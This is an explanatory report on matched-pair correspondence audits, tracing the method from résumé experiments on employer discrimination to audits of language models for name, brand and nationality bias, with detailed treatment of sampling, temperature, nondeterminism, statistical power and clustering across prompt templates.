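# Matched-Pair Audits of Brand and Nationality Preferences in Language Models: What They Can and Cannot Show

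## What is a matched-pair correspondence audit?

A correspondence audit is an experiment that sends fictitious, matched inputs to a decision-maker and compares the responses. Social scientists use it to detect discrimination when decision-makers have only written information about people. In the classic version, employers receive résumés of equal merit, some under names common among white Americans and some under names common among Black Americans. If the first group gets more replies, the difference is due to the names. British researchers were running such tests by 1970, and others have since applied the method to housing and to prosecutors' charging decisions. In the last few years, researchers have begun to test language models this way, varying brands and countries as well as personal names.

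In this report, the item is the content that stays fixed, such as a résumé, and the cue is the wording that signals the attribute being tested, such as a name. A matched pair is two inputs that differ only in that attribute. The gap is the difference in the rate of favourable responses, or in mean score, between the two cues.

### An audit of employers, step by step

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, ran the experiment that most later audits copy. They took real résumés, all more than six months old, from two job-search websites and removed the names and contact details. To avoid impersonating anyone, they used Boston résumés in Chicago and Chicago résumés in Boston, replacing the schools and employers with local ones. They sorted the résumés into a higher-quality and a lower-quality pool and added a few extras, such as a certificate,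 a foreign language or an honour, to the better ones.

The researchers then used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to pick first names that were far more frequent in one racial group than in the other. To check the list, they asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race they would guess. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many respondents did not perceive them as Black names, although they were distinctively Black in the birth records.

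For each suitable advertisement in the Sunday *Boston Globe* or *Chicago Tribune*, Bertrand and Mullainathan usually chose four résumés that fitted the job, two of higher quality and two of lower quality. Within each pair, they randomly assigned one résumé a Black-sounding name (Lakisha Washington, Jamal Jones) and the other a White-sounding name (Emily Walsh, Greg Baker). They faxed the applications and received messages on separate voicemail numbers for each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality. They counted an invitation to interview, by phone or e-mail, as a callback.

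Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers sent 4,870 résumés, half with White names and half with Black names. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with Black names, or about 235 callbacks against 157. The rate for White names was 3.20 percentage points higher, a relative difference of 50 percent. The researchers estimated that a White name increased callbacks by as much as eight additional years of experience did.

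When the same data are counted by advertisement, about 88 percent of employers treated the two sets of names equally, nearly always because they called nobody. Some 8.4 percent favoured the White names and 3.5 percent favoured the Black names. The average gap therefore comes from the minority of advertisements on which the names fared differently, and it doesn't describe the typical employer.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran the large modern version, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They applied through the hiring websites of 108 very large companies instead of answering newspaper advertisements, and aimed for 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, every one in a different county. They normally sent each vacancy eight applications, in four pairs of one Black and one white name. In total, they sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 jobs. Within 30 days,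 employers had tried to contact 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

That gap is two thirds the size of the 2004 gap in percentage points but only 9 percent in relative terms, because these employers answered far more applications overall. An audit's results can sound more or less alarming depending on which of the two scales it reports.

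Kline and colleagues sent enough applications to each company to estimate how much individual firms contributed to the racial gap. The fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women had the same contact rate on average, but the gender gap varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. An average gap of zero can therefore hide real gaps that cancel out, whether the average is taken over companies, prompts or products.

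### What random assignment does

One might suspect that the résumés under White names were simply better. The experiment rules this out by letting chance attach the names. Write $Y_i(W)$ for the response that application $i$ would get under a White name (1 for a callback, 0 for none) and $Y_i(B)$ for the response under a Black name. The quantity of interest is the average of the difference over all $N$ applications:

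$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,Y_i(W) - Y_i(B)\,\right]$$

Nobody can observe both terms for one application, because each goes out under one name. But if names are assigned at random, the applications with White names are a random sample of the whole set, and their callback rate estimates the average of $Y_i(W)$. The same is true of the applications with Black names. Random assignment also balances the two groups, on average, in experience, schooling, layout and anything the researchers failed to notice. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance, and its likely size can be calculated. In the 2004 data, 72 percent of the résumés in each group listed a college degree, and average experience was 7.86 years under White names and 7.83 under Black names.

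Each employer in these experiments received different résumés, because two copies of the same one under different names would have looked odd. No employer therefore saw a matched pair in the strict sense. The résumés were matched across the experiment as a whole, with a given résumé sometimes carrying one kind of name and sometimes the other. With a language model, the researcher can send the same text twice and change only the name.

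A gap in outcomes between real applicants does not by itself show discrimination. Suppose an employer interviews 30 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants. The employer may be discriminating, or the two groups may differ in something the employer can see and the researcher cannot. Bertrand and Mullainathan used an experiment because employers see more about job seekers than survey data include.

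In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) carried out both analyses on the files of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to rate each one from 1 to 5. They first calculated the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by another's. New York City requires a figure of this kind from employers who use automated hiring tools, and US regulators have treated a ratio of 80 percent or less as a warning sign. The result depended on the cut-off. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants if only a 5 counted as selection, and worse if a 4 was enough. At a cut-off of 3, the groups were about level. The estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones could not have separated the model's behaviour from differences among the applicants.

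The second step was a correspondence audit. The team made eight synthetic versions of every real file, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and other signs of race or sex. Across eight models, ratings were moderately higher for female versions than for male ones, and generally higher for Black, Hispanic and Asian versions than for white ones. The applicants' qualifications cannot explain these differences, because they were the same in every version of a file.

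However, the audit can miss bias that operates through details it doesn't vary. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a system that deletes names and pronouns before it rates anyone. It would pass a name audit perfectly but could still mark down one group through other clues to race or gender in the file. In their *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues report that a simple statistical model could predict applicants' race and gender from the redacted files about as well as from the originals.

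### What "discrimination" covers

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means acting on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a rule that does not mention the characteristic but falls more heavily on one group without sound justification. The standard example of disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which a company required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement disproportionately excluded Black employees, and the company could not show that the diploma mattered for the work. Disparate impact is currently in dispute. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional. *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the opinion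 does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims.

Economists classify discrimination by motive. In taste-based discrimination, an employer, or the employer's staff or customers, would rather not deal with a group and will bear a cost to avoid it. In statistical discrimination, the employer has no such aversion but uses group membership to estimate something it can't observe, such as productivity.

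An audit measures a gap in treatment but not the motive behind it. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for evidence of motive by comparing résumés of different quality. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent under White names but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent under Black names. Neither distaste for Black applicants nor the use of race to guess at skills explains this well. An employer acting on distaste should give up more by rejecting a stronger applicant, and an employer using race to guess at skills should respond more to proof of skill from Black applicants, not less. Kline and colleagues don't try to identify the motive and say that they measure disparate treatment, "however motivated".

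Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) question even that label in *What's in a Name?*, an audit of GPT-4 and other models. They argue that such a design isolates the effect of a name, not of race, so what it finds may be disparate impact, depending on whether the disparity has a justification. The label fits if a name conveys race and little else, because an employer who responds to the name is then responding to race. If the name also conveys social class, their more cautious reading is better.

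### A language model as the decision-maker

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the design of Kline and colleagues to fourteen language models. A template, the fixed wording into which researchers insert items and cues, told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. A real job posting and an invented candidate followed. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues describe the GPT-3.5 gap as larger than the gap among human employers, which they give as 1.6 points. The published figure for employers is 2.1 points, so the two gaps are practically equal.

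A model's "yes" comes about in an unusual way. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token it could write next, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token at random in proportion to them. That token joins the text and the process repeats. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how much room chance gets:

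$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and "yes" scores one unit higher. It answers "yes" 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 percent at 0.5, and 62 percent at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the top-scoring token every time, so in principle the same input always gets the same answer. Gao and colleagues used this setting. At ordinary settings, the model samples each response, so the same input can get different answers. Gaebler and colleagues kept the default temperature and found in preliminary runs that ratings of the same applicant varied by around half a point on the five-point scale. Haim and colleagues sent every combination of 42 prompts and 40 names 100 times, for a total of 168,000 responses.

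### What the design relied on

The employer experiments were persuasive in large part because the vacancies were real. Employers meant to fill these jobs, and calling an applicant took time and committed the firm to an interview. An average over such vacancies also describes how these employers treat the people who apply to them. Gao and colleagues kept the real postings, but no job depended on the model's answer, and audits of brands and countries often have no applicants at all.

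The employers also did not know they were part of a test. Older studies had sent trained actors to interviews, and Bertrand and Mullainathan objected that the actors knew the purpose and might unintentionally act in ways that produced the expected result. Written applications avoid this problem, but an employer can still notice a pattern, so Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs and never used the same full name twice at one firm. A model that receives each candidate in a separate conversation has no second résumé to compare, though the wording of a single prompt can change its behaviour. Haim and colleagues signalled race through names partly because GPT-4 often refused to answer when the prompt stated a person's race outright.

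The last requirement is that the cue signal only one thing, which random assignment does not ensure. Randomization can balance the résumés across names, but it cannot separate a name from its other associations. Bertrand and Mullainathan worried most about social class. Among babies with the White female names in their study, 91.7 percent had mothers who had finished high school, against 61.0 percent for the Black female names. If class drove the callback gap, names from poorer backgrounds should have done worse within each race, but in all four groups of names the correlation ran slightly the other way. This is a weak test, since each group had nine or fewer names. Kline and colleagues used a longer list and also could not show that individual first names mattered once race and sex were fixed. That is fairly good evidence for first names, but it does not carry over to a brand or a country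 of origin, which readers may also take as information about price or quality.

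## What does the design estimate when the subject is a language model?

An audit of a language model estimates the difference between two probabilities, which are the model's chances of giving a particular answer when the prompt contains one cue and when it contains the other. Because the model samples its answers, one response is weak evidence of how it treats a cue. In an audit of employers, the researcher records a single response to each application, which is whether the employer calls the applicant.

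### The gap on one input and the average gap

Take a model $m$, a template $t$, an item $i$ and a cue $a$. Let $p_m(t,i,a)$ be the probability of a favourable response when the auditor inserts that item and that cue into that template. For two cues $A$ and $B$, the gap on this one input is

$$\delta_m(t,i) = p_m(t,i,A) - p_m(t,i,B)$$

If a model recommends a blender 70 percent of the time under one brand name and 62 percent under another, the gap is 8 percentage points. Auditors usually report the average over the set of templates $T$ and the set of items $I$ that they chose:

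$$\text{gap}_m = \frac{1}{|T|\,|I|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{i \in I}\delta_m(t,i)$$

When the response is a price or a rating, the mean response takes the place of $p$.

The early audits of language models measured $p$ in two ways. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) read it directly in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions about decisions such as granting a visa or approving a mortgage, and kept 70 of them. "Yes" was always the good outcome for the person. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the probability that the company's model, Claude 2.0, assigned to "yes" as its next token, so they did not need to sample answers. The model favoured women, non-binary people and people who were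 not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The race effects were smaller when names signalled race than when the prompt stated it.

This shortcut requires access to the token probabilities and an answer that begins with the verdict. Otherwise the auditor has to average draws (single responses sampled for one exact input), as Haim and colleagues did. In one of their scenarios, a buyer asked GPT-4 for an opening offer on a bicycle or a car, and the suggested offer was much lower when the seller had a name associated with Black Americans. When the prompt included an estimate of the item's value, the offers were nearly identical. The average gap across these templates therefore depends on how many include an estimate.

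The average also depends on the scale used to measure the differences. Tamkin and colleagues averaged differences in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a probability already near 1 has little room to rise. An increase of one unit in log odds raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but raises a probability of 95 percent only to 98 percent. Readers therefore need to know the baseline probability to convert a result in log odds into percentage points.

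The subscript $m$ covers a model's configuration as well as its name. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) defines a model's response as a random variable whose distribution depends on the model, the prompt, the inputs and decoding settings such as temperature. These factors can change the results substantially. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave the same invented patients to 24 configurations of 17 models. The reference patient, a white man, received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the configuration. Differences between patients were far smaller than differences between configurations, though the configurations also varied in provider and prompt format.

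Most auditors use a programming interface, or API, and their results describe the API, which can differ from the consumer version of the product. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent shopping questions to ChatGPT's website and, a fraction of a second later, to OpenAI's API. On average, the two answers shared 12 percent of the web domains they cited, while repeated answers from the website shared 26 percent. The researchers could not confirm that both ran the same model, and outside auditors usually can't either.

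### The same distribution, not the same answer

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a clinical agent based on a language model exactly the same description of a heart patient twice. The agent recommended intensive care the first time but not the second. Across sixteen invented cases, two runs on the same input led to different actions 8.7 percent of the time. If the researchers had changed the patient's race between runs, some of the answers would have differed anyway.

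Identical treatment therefore means that both versions of an input get the same distribution of answers. For a yes-or-no question, a single probability determines the distribution, so the requirement is $p_m(t,i,A) = p_m(t,i,B)$. For ratings, equal means are not enough, because a model that always gives one brand a 3 and gives another a 1 or a 5 with equal probability has a mean gap of zero but doesn't treat the brands alike. Free text is even harder to compare because there is no obvious number to average. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, sample many responses to each version, measure how similar in meaning they are, and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance.

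A common shortcut is to count how often the answer changes when the cue changes. Auditors call this the flip rate, and it is a poor measure of the gap. Suppose a model says "yes" to brand $A$ 60 percent of the time and to brand $B$ 50 percent of the time. With one independent draw for each, the answers differ in half of all pairs. If the model said "yes" to both brands 50 percent of the time, the answers would also differ in half of all pairs. Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general formula. Writing $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the two probabilities, the expected flip rate is

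$$p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,2p_A(1-p_A) + 2p_B(1-p_B)\,\right] + (p_A - p_B)^2$$

The bracketed terms are the rates at which two runs of the same version give different answers. The gap is squared, so a gap of 10 percentage points adds only one point to the flip rate.

Recording the direction of each disagreement solves this problem. In the example, $A$ gets a "yes" and $B$ a "no" in 30 percent of pairs, and the reverse happens in 20 percent. The difference is 10 points, which equals the gap in "yes" rates.

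Two identical answers can also hide a difference in probability. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probability of "yes" that falls from 0.95 to 0.85. "Yes" is the more likely answer in both cases, so comparing only the most likely answers shows no difference. Audits at a temperature of zero, such as the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, record only the most likely answer, so the gap on a yes-or-no input can in principle only be −1, 0 or 1. If a brand name lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.85 on every item, an audit at a temperature of 1 would find a gap of 10 percentage points and an audit at zero would find none. If it lowered the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the gap would be 2 points at a temperature of 1 and 100 points at zero. Neither setting is correct in general, so auditors should use the one that the model's users will get.

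A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee a fixed answer either. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no inconsistent answers at that setting in three of four models on their own computer, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave inconsistent answers in 22 of 960 comparisons. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, traced the cause to rounding. The processor handles several users' prompts together, the mix of prompts affects the order of the arithmetic, and rounding makes the token probabilities vary slightly with that order. The effect was noticeable for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. So for a hosted model, $p$ is an average over conditions that the auditor can't see.

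### One employer and one model

Employers can be inconsistent too. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) assign every job $j$ two callback probabilities, $p_{jw}$ for applications with white names and $p_{jb}$ for applications with Black names. They define a job as discriminatory when $p_{jw} \neq p_{jb}$. This is the same idea as a gap on one input, and an employer can meet the definition before turning anyone away. But each job in the experiments they reanalysed received only four or eight applications, and Kline and Walters expect that hundreds would overwhelm an employer.

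With so few applications to each job, chance can look like discrimination. An employer who calls every applicant with a probability of one half, regardless of race, will call both of two white applicants and neither of two Black applicants one time in sixteen. Kline and Walters therefore combine the evidence from each job with evidence from all the others.

If employers do not discriminate and call exactly two of the four applicants, every pair is equally likely, and both will be white in one case out of six. If 600 jobs each call two applicants, and both are white in 300 cases, chance accounts for at most about 100 of the 300. At least two thirds of the 300 jobs therefore discriminate, although nobody can say which ones. Kline and Walters applied a fuller version of this argument to a 2015 experiment with recent graduates and put the share at 85 percent or more.

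In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, 3.5 percent of employers favoured the Black names, but this may be due to chance. Kline and Walters estimate that at least 13 percent of the jobs discriminated against Black applicants, but they can explain the callbacks without assuming that any job discriminated against white applicants.

Identifying individual discriminators is much harder than estimating how many there are. Kline and Walters estimate that a regulator who sent ten applications to every job could identify 7 to 10 percent of the discriminating jobs while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2 percent of the others.

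An auditor can query a language model thousands of times. Each fresh session has no memory of the last, so the auditor can treat the responses as independent, an assumption Kline and Walters had to check for employers. The auditor can therefore measure the gap on a single input as precisely as the budget allows, without inferring it from other inputs, though small gaps take many responses to measure. Measuring inputs individually lets the auditor distinguish a model that slightly favours a brand on every item from one that strongly favours it on a few. It also reveals gaps in opposite directions, which cancel in the average.

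More draws per input improve the estimate only for the inputs the auditor chose. Bellibatlu and colleagues made 800 model calls to measure how often repeated runs of their agent disagreed, but they count sixteen independent cases, because rerunning one case provides no information about another. They found a disagreement rate of 8.7 percent, whereas an earlier pass over four cases had given 13.6 percent. An auditor who wants only the average gap can use one draw per cue on each of many items, and should use repeated draws only for questions about particular items.

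Repetition also cannot show what the model infers from the cue. Yang and colleagues point out that such tests estimate an average effect of the particular wordings used, which may differ from the effect of the attribute they are meant to signal. A thousand draws on "made in China" measure the effect of that phrase very precisely but do not show whether the model responded to the country or to an expectation about price. Repetition cannot replace realistic items either, such as the real applicants' files that Gaebler and colleagues used.

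### Three designs

Researchers use the word "audit" for three different experiments on language models, and only two of them are matched-pair audits.

In the one-at-a-time design, the model receives one item with one cue and gives a rating or a decision. In a separate session, it receives the same item with the other cue. This design most closely resembles the employer experiments, and the formula for $\delta_m$ describes it directly.

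In a side-by-side comparison, both cues appear in one prompt and the model chooses or ranks. The design now estimates the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$, which should be one half if the cue has no effect and each cue appears equally often in each position. Baldwin (2025), in *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models*, asked two OpenAI models to give a mathematics award to one of two students, whose first names signalled race. Both students had the same total score but had answered different questions correctly. Every pair of answer sheets produced four prompts, so that each sheet appeared under each name and each name came first equally often. GPT-3.5 made a choice in 1,596 of 2,000 prompts and picked the Black student in 66.5 percent of those choices. When GPT-4 chose, it picked the Black student 51.3 percent of the time, which is consistent with chance, but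 it chose in only 567 prompts, little more than a quarter of the total. It declined to choose in the rest, which one could fairly count as equal treatment.

Allowing ties can leave the auditor with no choices to analyze. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models to rank four copies of one application under different names, and the models tied them every time. To get an estimate, the researchers had to use applications of unequal quality, with each race appearing equally often at every quality level and list position. This design is still matched, but across the whole set of prompts rather than within any one of them.

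One-at-a-time and side-by-side audits can give different results for the same model and both be correct. Suppose a model always says that each of two phones, identical except for brand, is a good purchase. The one-at-a-time gap is then zero, but the model might still always choose the same brand when asked to pick one. The side-by-side result is more relevant to a shopper comparing phones, and the one-at-a-time result is more relevant to someone asking about a phone they have already found.

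In an open-recommendation audit, which has no matched content, the auditor describes a need and records which brands the model names. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked six models for up to five brands in each of five product categories, 40 times per model and category, and used the resulting 1,200 lists to estimate the probability that each brand appears. For cordless drills, DeWalt was in every list and Craftsman in none. Repeating the question is as necessary here as in a matched-pair audit. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent ChatGPT the same shopping question twice, the two answers shared on average only 18 percent of their products, although inconsistent product names make that figure somewhat too low.

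DeWalt and Craftsman are real companies whose drills, prices and reviews differ, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the brand name, however many lists the auditor collects. Comparing interview rates between real groups of applicants has the same weakness. Malthouse and colleagues call their study observational and make no causal claims. An auditor can build a matched pair around an open request by changing a detail about the user, such as the country they live in, and comparing the lists, but this measures the effect of the user's country on the recommendations. To measure the effect of a brand name, the auditor has to attach different names to the same product.

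## How much of a difference between paired answers is chance?

If a model has the same probability $p$ of answering "yes" for each of two brands, its answers will differ in a share $2p(1-p)$ of pairs on average. That is 50 percent of pairs at $p = 0.5$ and 18 percent at $p = 0.9$, so a single pair with different answers doesn't show that the model prefers either brand.

With $n$ draws per cue, the auditor compares two rates of "yes". Even if the true rates are equal, the measured gap will differ from zero by chance. The standard error gives the typical size of that difference:

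$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At $p = 0.5$ and 100 draws per cue, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. Roughly one audit in twenty would show a gap of 14 points or more, in either direction, for a model that has no true gap.

The power of an audit is its probability of detecting a gap of a given size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. For two cues on one input, it becomes

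$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\frac{2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap the auditor wants to detect. The two $z$ values are usually 1.96, for a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, for 80 percent power. At $p = 0.5$, detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 390 draws per cue, a gap of 5 points about 1,570, and a gap of 1 point about 39,000.

Small audits miss most modest gaps and overestimate the ones they find. With 100 draws per cue, a true gap of 5 points reaches statistical significance about 11 percent of the time. When it does, the measured gap is at least 14 points, nearly three times the true one.

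Żatuchin (2026) points out in *The Dice Roll Method* that several published brand audits used only five runs per prompt. Żatuchin simulated audits that count the brands named in answers to two versions of a prompt. With five runs of each version, a standard test detected a large difference only 15 to 19 percent of the time, and reaching 80 percent power took 15 to 25 runs. Five runs can still look sufficient when judged by a reliability coefficient, which was 0.96 out of 1 across 250 different questions. It was that high because the questions differed so much that a few runs were enough to tell them apart. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company whose product uses the protocol, and withdrew several results from the paper's first version because they came from synthetic data. The power figures are from a new simulation in the corrected version.

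### Why more draws are not enough

Extra draws only reduce the noise from sampling answers. The gap itself may also vary from one template to another, say with a standard deviation of $s$. If an auditor uses $T$ templates and takes $n$ draws per cue in each, the variance of the average gap is

$$\frac{s^2}{T} + \frac{2p(1-p)}{Tn}$$

With $s = 0.10$, $p = 0.5$ and a budget of 10,000 calls, five templates with 1,000 draws per cue give a standard error of 4.6 points, while fifty templates with 100 draws per cue give 1.7 points. Both designs use the same total number of draws, so the second term is the same in each. The improvement comes entirely from the first term, which depends only on the number of templates.

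An auditor who pooled the answers from the five templates and treated them as independent would report a standard error of 1.0 point instead of 4.6. Even if the average gap over all templates of this kind were zero, that auditor would find a significant gap about two times in three. Draws from a given template are independent of each other once the template is fixed, but they all share its peculiarities. The 5,000 pairs therefore estimate the average gap about as precisely as 240 pairs that each came from a different template.

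Statisticians call such groups clusters. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled after allowing for clustering. The simplest remedy in an audit is to compute one gap per template and treat those gaps as the data. With so few data points, the interval must also be wider. For five templates, the 95 percent interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side (about 13 points in the example) instead of 1.96.

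In Żatuchin's data, Google's Gemini model named an average of 11.3 brands when asked for gifts for male recipients and 12.9 for female recipients. Each average came from 20 answers, but these covered only two kinds of recipient. A regression gave a p-value of 0.089, not far from the usual threshold of 0.05. Żatuchin then reassigned the labels "male" and "female" among the four kinds of recipient in every possible way, and the p-value rose to 0.67. There are only six ways to label two kinds male and two female. Swapping the labels in any of them gives an equally large difference, so this test can never give a p-value below one third, however many answers are collected about the same four kinds of recipient.

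Items form clusters in the same way as templates. If every item appears in every template, the variance has a term for each source:

$$\frac{s_T^2}{T} + \frac{s_I^2}{I} + \frac{s_{TI}^2}{TI} + \frac{2p(1-p)}{TIn}$$

The first two terms describe how much the gap varies between templates and between the $I$ items, and the third covers particular combinations of the two. Using more items does not reduce the template term. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a similar formula to show that ordinary confidence intervals become less trustworthy as the number of items grows, because the intervals keep narrowing while the error from using one prompt stays the same.

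Whether the template term belongs in the calculation depends on the claim. A shop that runs one fixed prompt can leave it out, because the shop only wants to know the gap under that prompt. A researcher who writes "the model favours domestic brands" must include it, because that claim covers other prompts too. NIST's *New Report* (2026) makes the same distinction for ordinary tests, separating accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second needs wider error bars, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider population.

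### How much do templates matter in practice?

The evidence on how much of the difference is chance is mixed. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four models questions from three benchmarks, with each question in seven equivalent wordings, and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's answers disagreed in 6.6 percent of repeated samples and 17.2 percent of answers to different wordings.

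Messing found much smaller effects of wording. When language models judged whether chatbot responses were safe, the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the variance in the average score, while the choice of judge accounted for 44 percent. Using a model to score free text in a brand audit therefore adds another source of error. The effect of the prompt also depends on what is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36 percent of the variance in how original the answers were but only 4 percent of the variance in how much the models produced. Repeated sampling explained 11 percent of the variance in originality and 34 percent in quantity.

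However, these studies measured how wording changes the overall level of the scores, whereas $s$ is the variation in the gap. A template changes the gap only if it makes the model more generous to one brand than to the other. The bargaining prompts of Haim and colleagues are an example of a large $s$, since the racial gap in opening offers nearly vanished when the prompt included an estimate of the item's value. By contrast, Vohra and Ravikiran detected no change in their hiring gap when they tested two paraphrases.

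An auditor therefore needs a pilot study to estimate $s$. The spread of gaps across templates overstates it, because each gap also contains sampling noise. Suppose the gaps from a pilot with 100 draws per cue have a standard deviation of 12 points. Sampling alone would produce about 7, and subtracting the variances ($12^2 - 7^2$) leaves an $s$ of roughly 10. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the two sources of variation separately, with ten random seeds on one wording and one answer to each of thirty wordings. If a model refuses nearly every time, the paper records the sampling noise as undefined rather than zero, so that constant refusal isn't mistaken for a stable opinion.

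A large $s$ is a reason to spread a fixed number of calls over as many different prompts as possible. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, spread their calls this way to test whether the language of a question affects which country's rules a chatbot applies. They collected one response for each combination of 60 prompts, seven models, two languages and three system prompts, for a total of 2,520.

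### What pairing removes

Some products are easier to recommend than others, whatever the brand. If an auditor tested brand $A$ on one set of products and brand $B$ on another, luck in the choice of products would add to the gap. Pairing removes that luck. For one draw per cue on each of $N$ items, Miller's formula is

$$\text{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \text{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(p_A, p_B)}{N}$$

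where the covariance measures how far the two brands do well on the same items. Suppose the probability of a "yes" is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across 1,000 items and the brand makes no difference. The standard error is 2.2 points without pairing and 1.8 with it. What remains is pure sampling noise, because the model still produces the two answers in a pair independently. If the probability were 0.5 for every item, pairing would not improve precision at all.

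Averaging several draws per item reduces the remaining noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on many tests and found that after pairing, noise from sampling answers was usually larger than noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two typical models had to be 11 points to be significant. Pairing lowered that to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowered it to between 2 and 4. Repetition is useful here because the set of problems is fixed. An auditor with fifty real product listings is in the same position, but one who can write new items should do that first, because each new item reduces both kinds of noise.

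An auditor can also pair the sampling noise by using the same random numbers to pick the tokens for both cues. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) develops this method for comparing models. The method changes how often two answers agree but not each model's distribution of answers. Suppose the chance of a one-word "yes" is 60 percent for brand $A$ and 50 percent for brand $B$. With separate random numbers, the answers differ in 50 percent of pairs. With shared ones, they differ in 10 percent, always in favour of $A$, and the standard error at 100 pairs falls from 7 percentage points to 3. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies a related technique to detecting bias. The auditor has to control the random numbers, which is easiest when the model runs on the auditor's own computer.

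### Does a temperature of zero remove the noise?

Even at a temperature of zero, a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports sending an open-weight Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

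Thinking Machines Lab found that the main cause of the rounding differences behind this is the number of requests the server is handling at once, because the server splits up its sums differently as that number changes. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable timing of parallel calculations on the chip. The server would return the same text if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what other users send. An auditor should therefore mix the two cues in random order. If all the questions about one brand went out at a busy hour and all the questions about the other went out at a quiet hour, the difference in load could in principle look like a difference between brands.

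The lab rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the method into SGLang, a program for running language models. The method helps auditors who run a model themselves, but users of a commercial service depend on the provider to adopt it.

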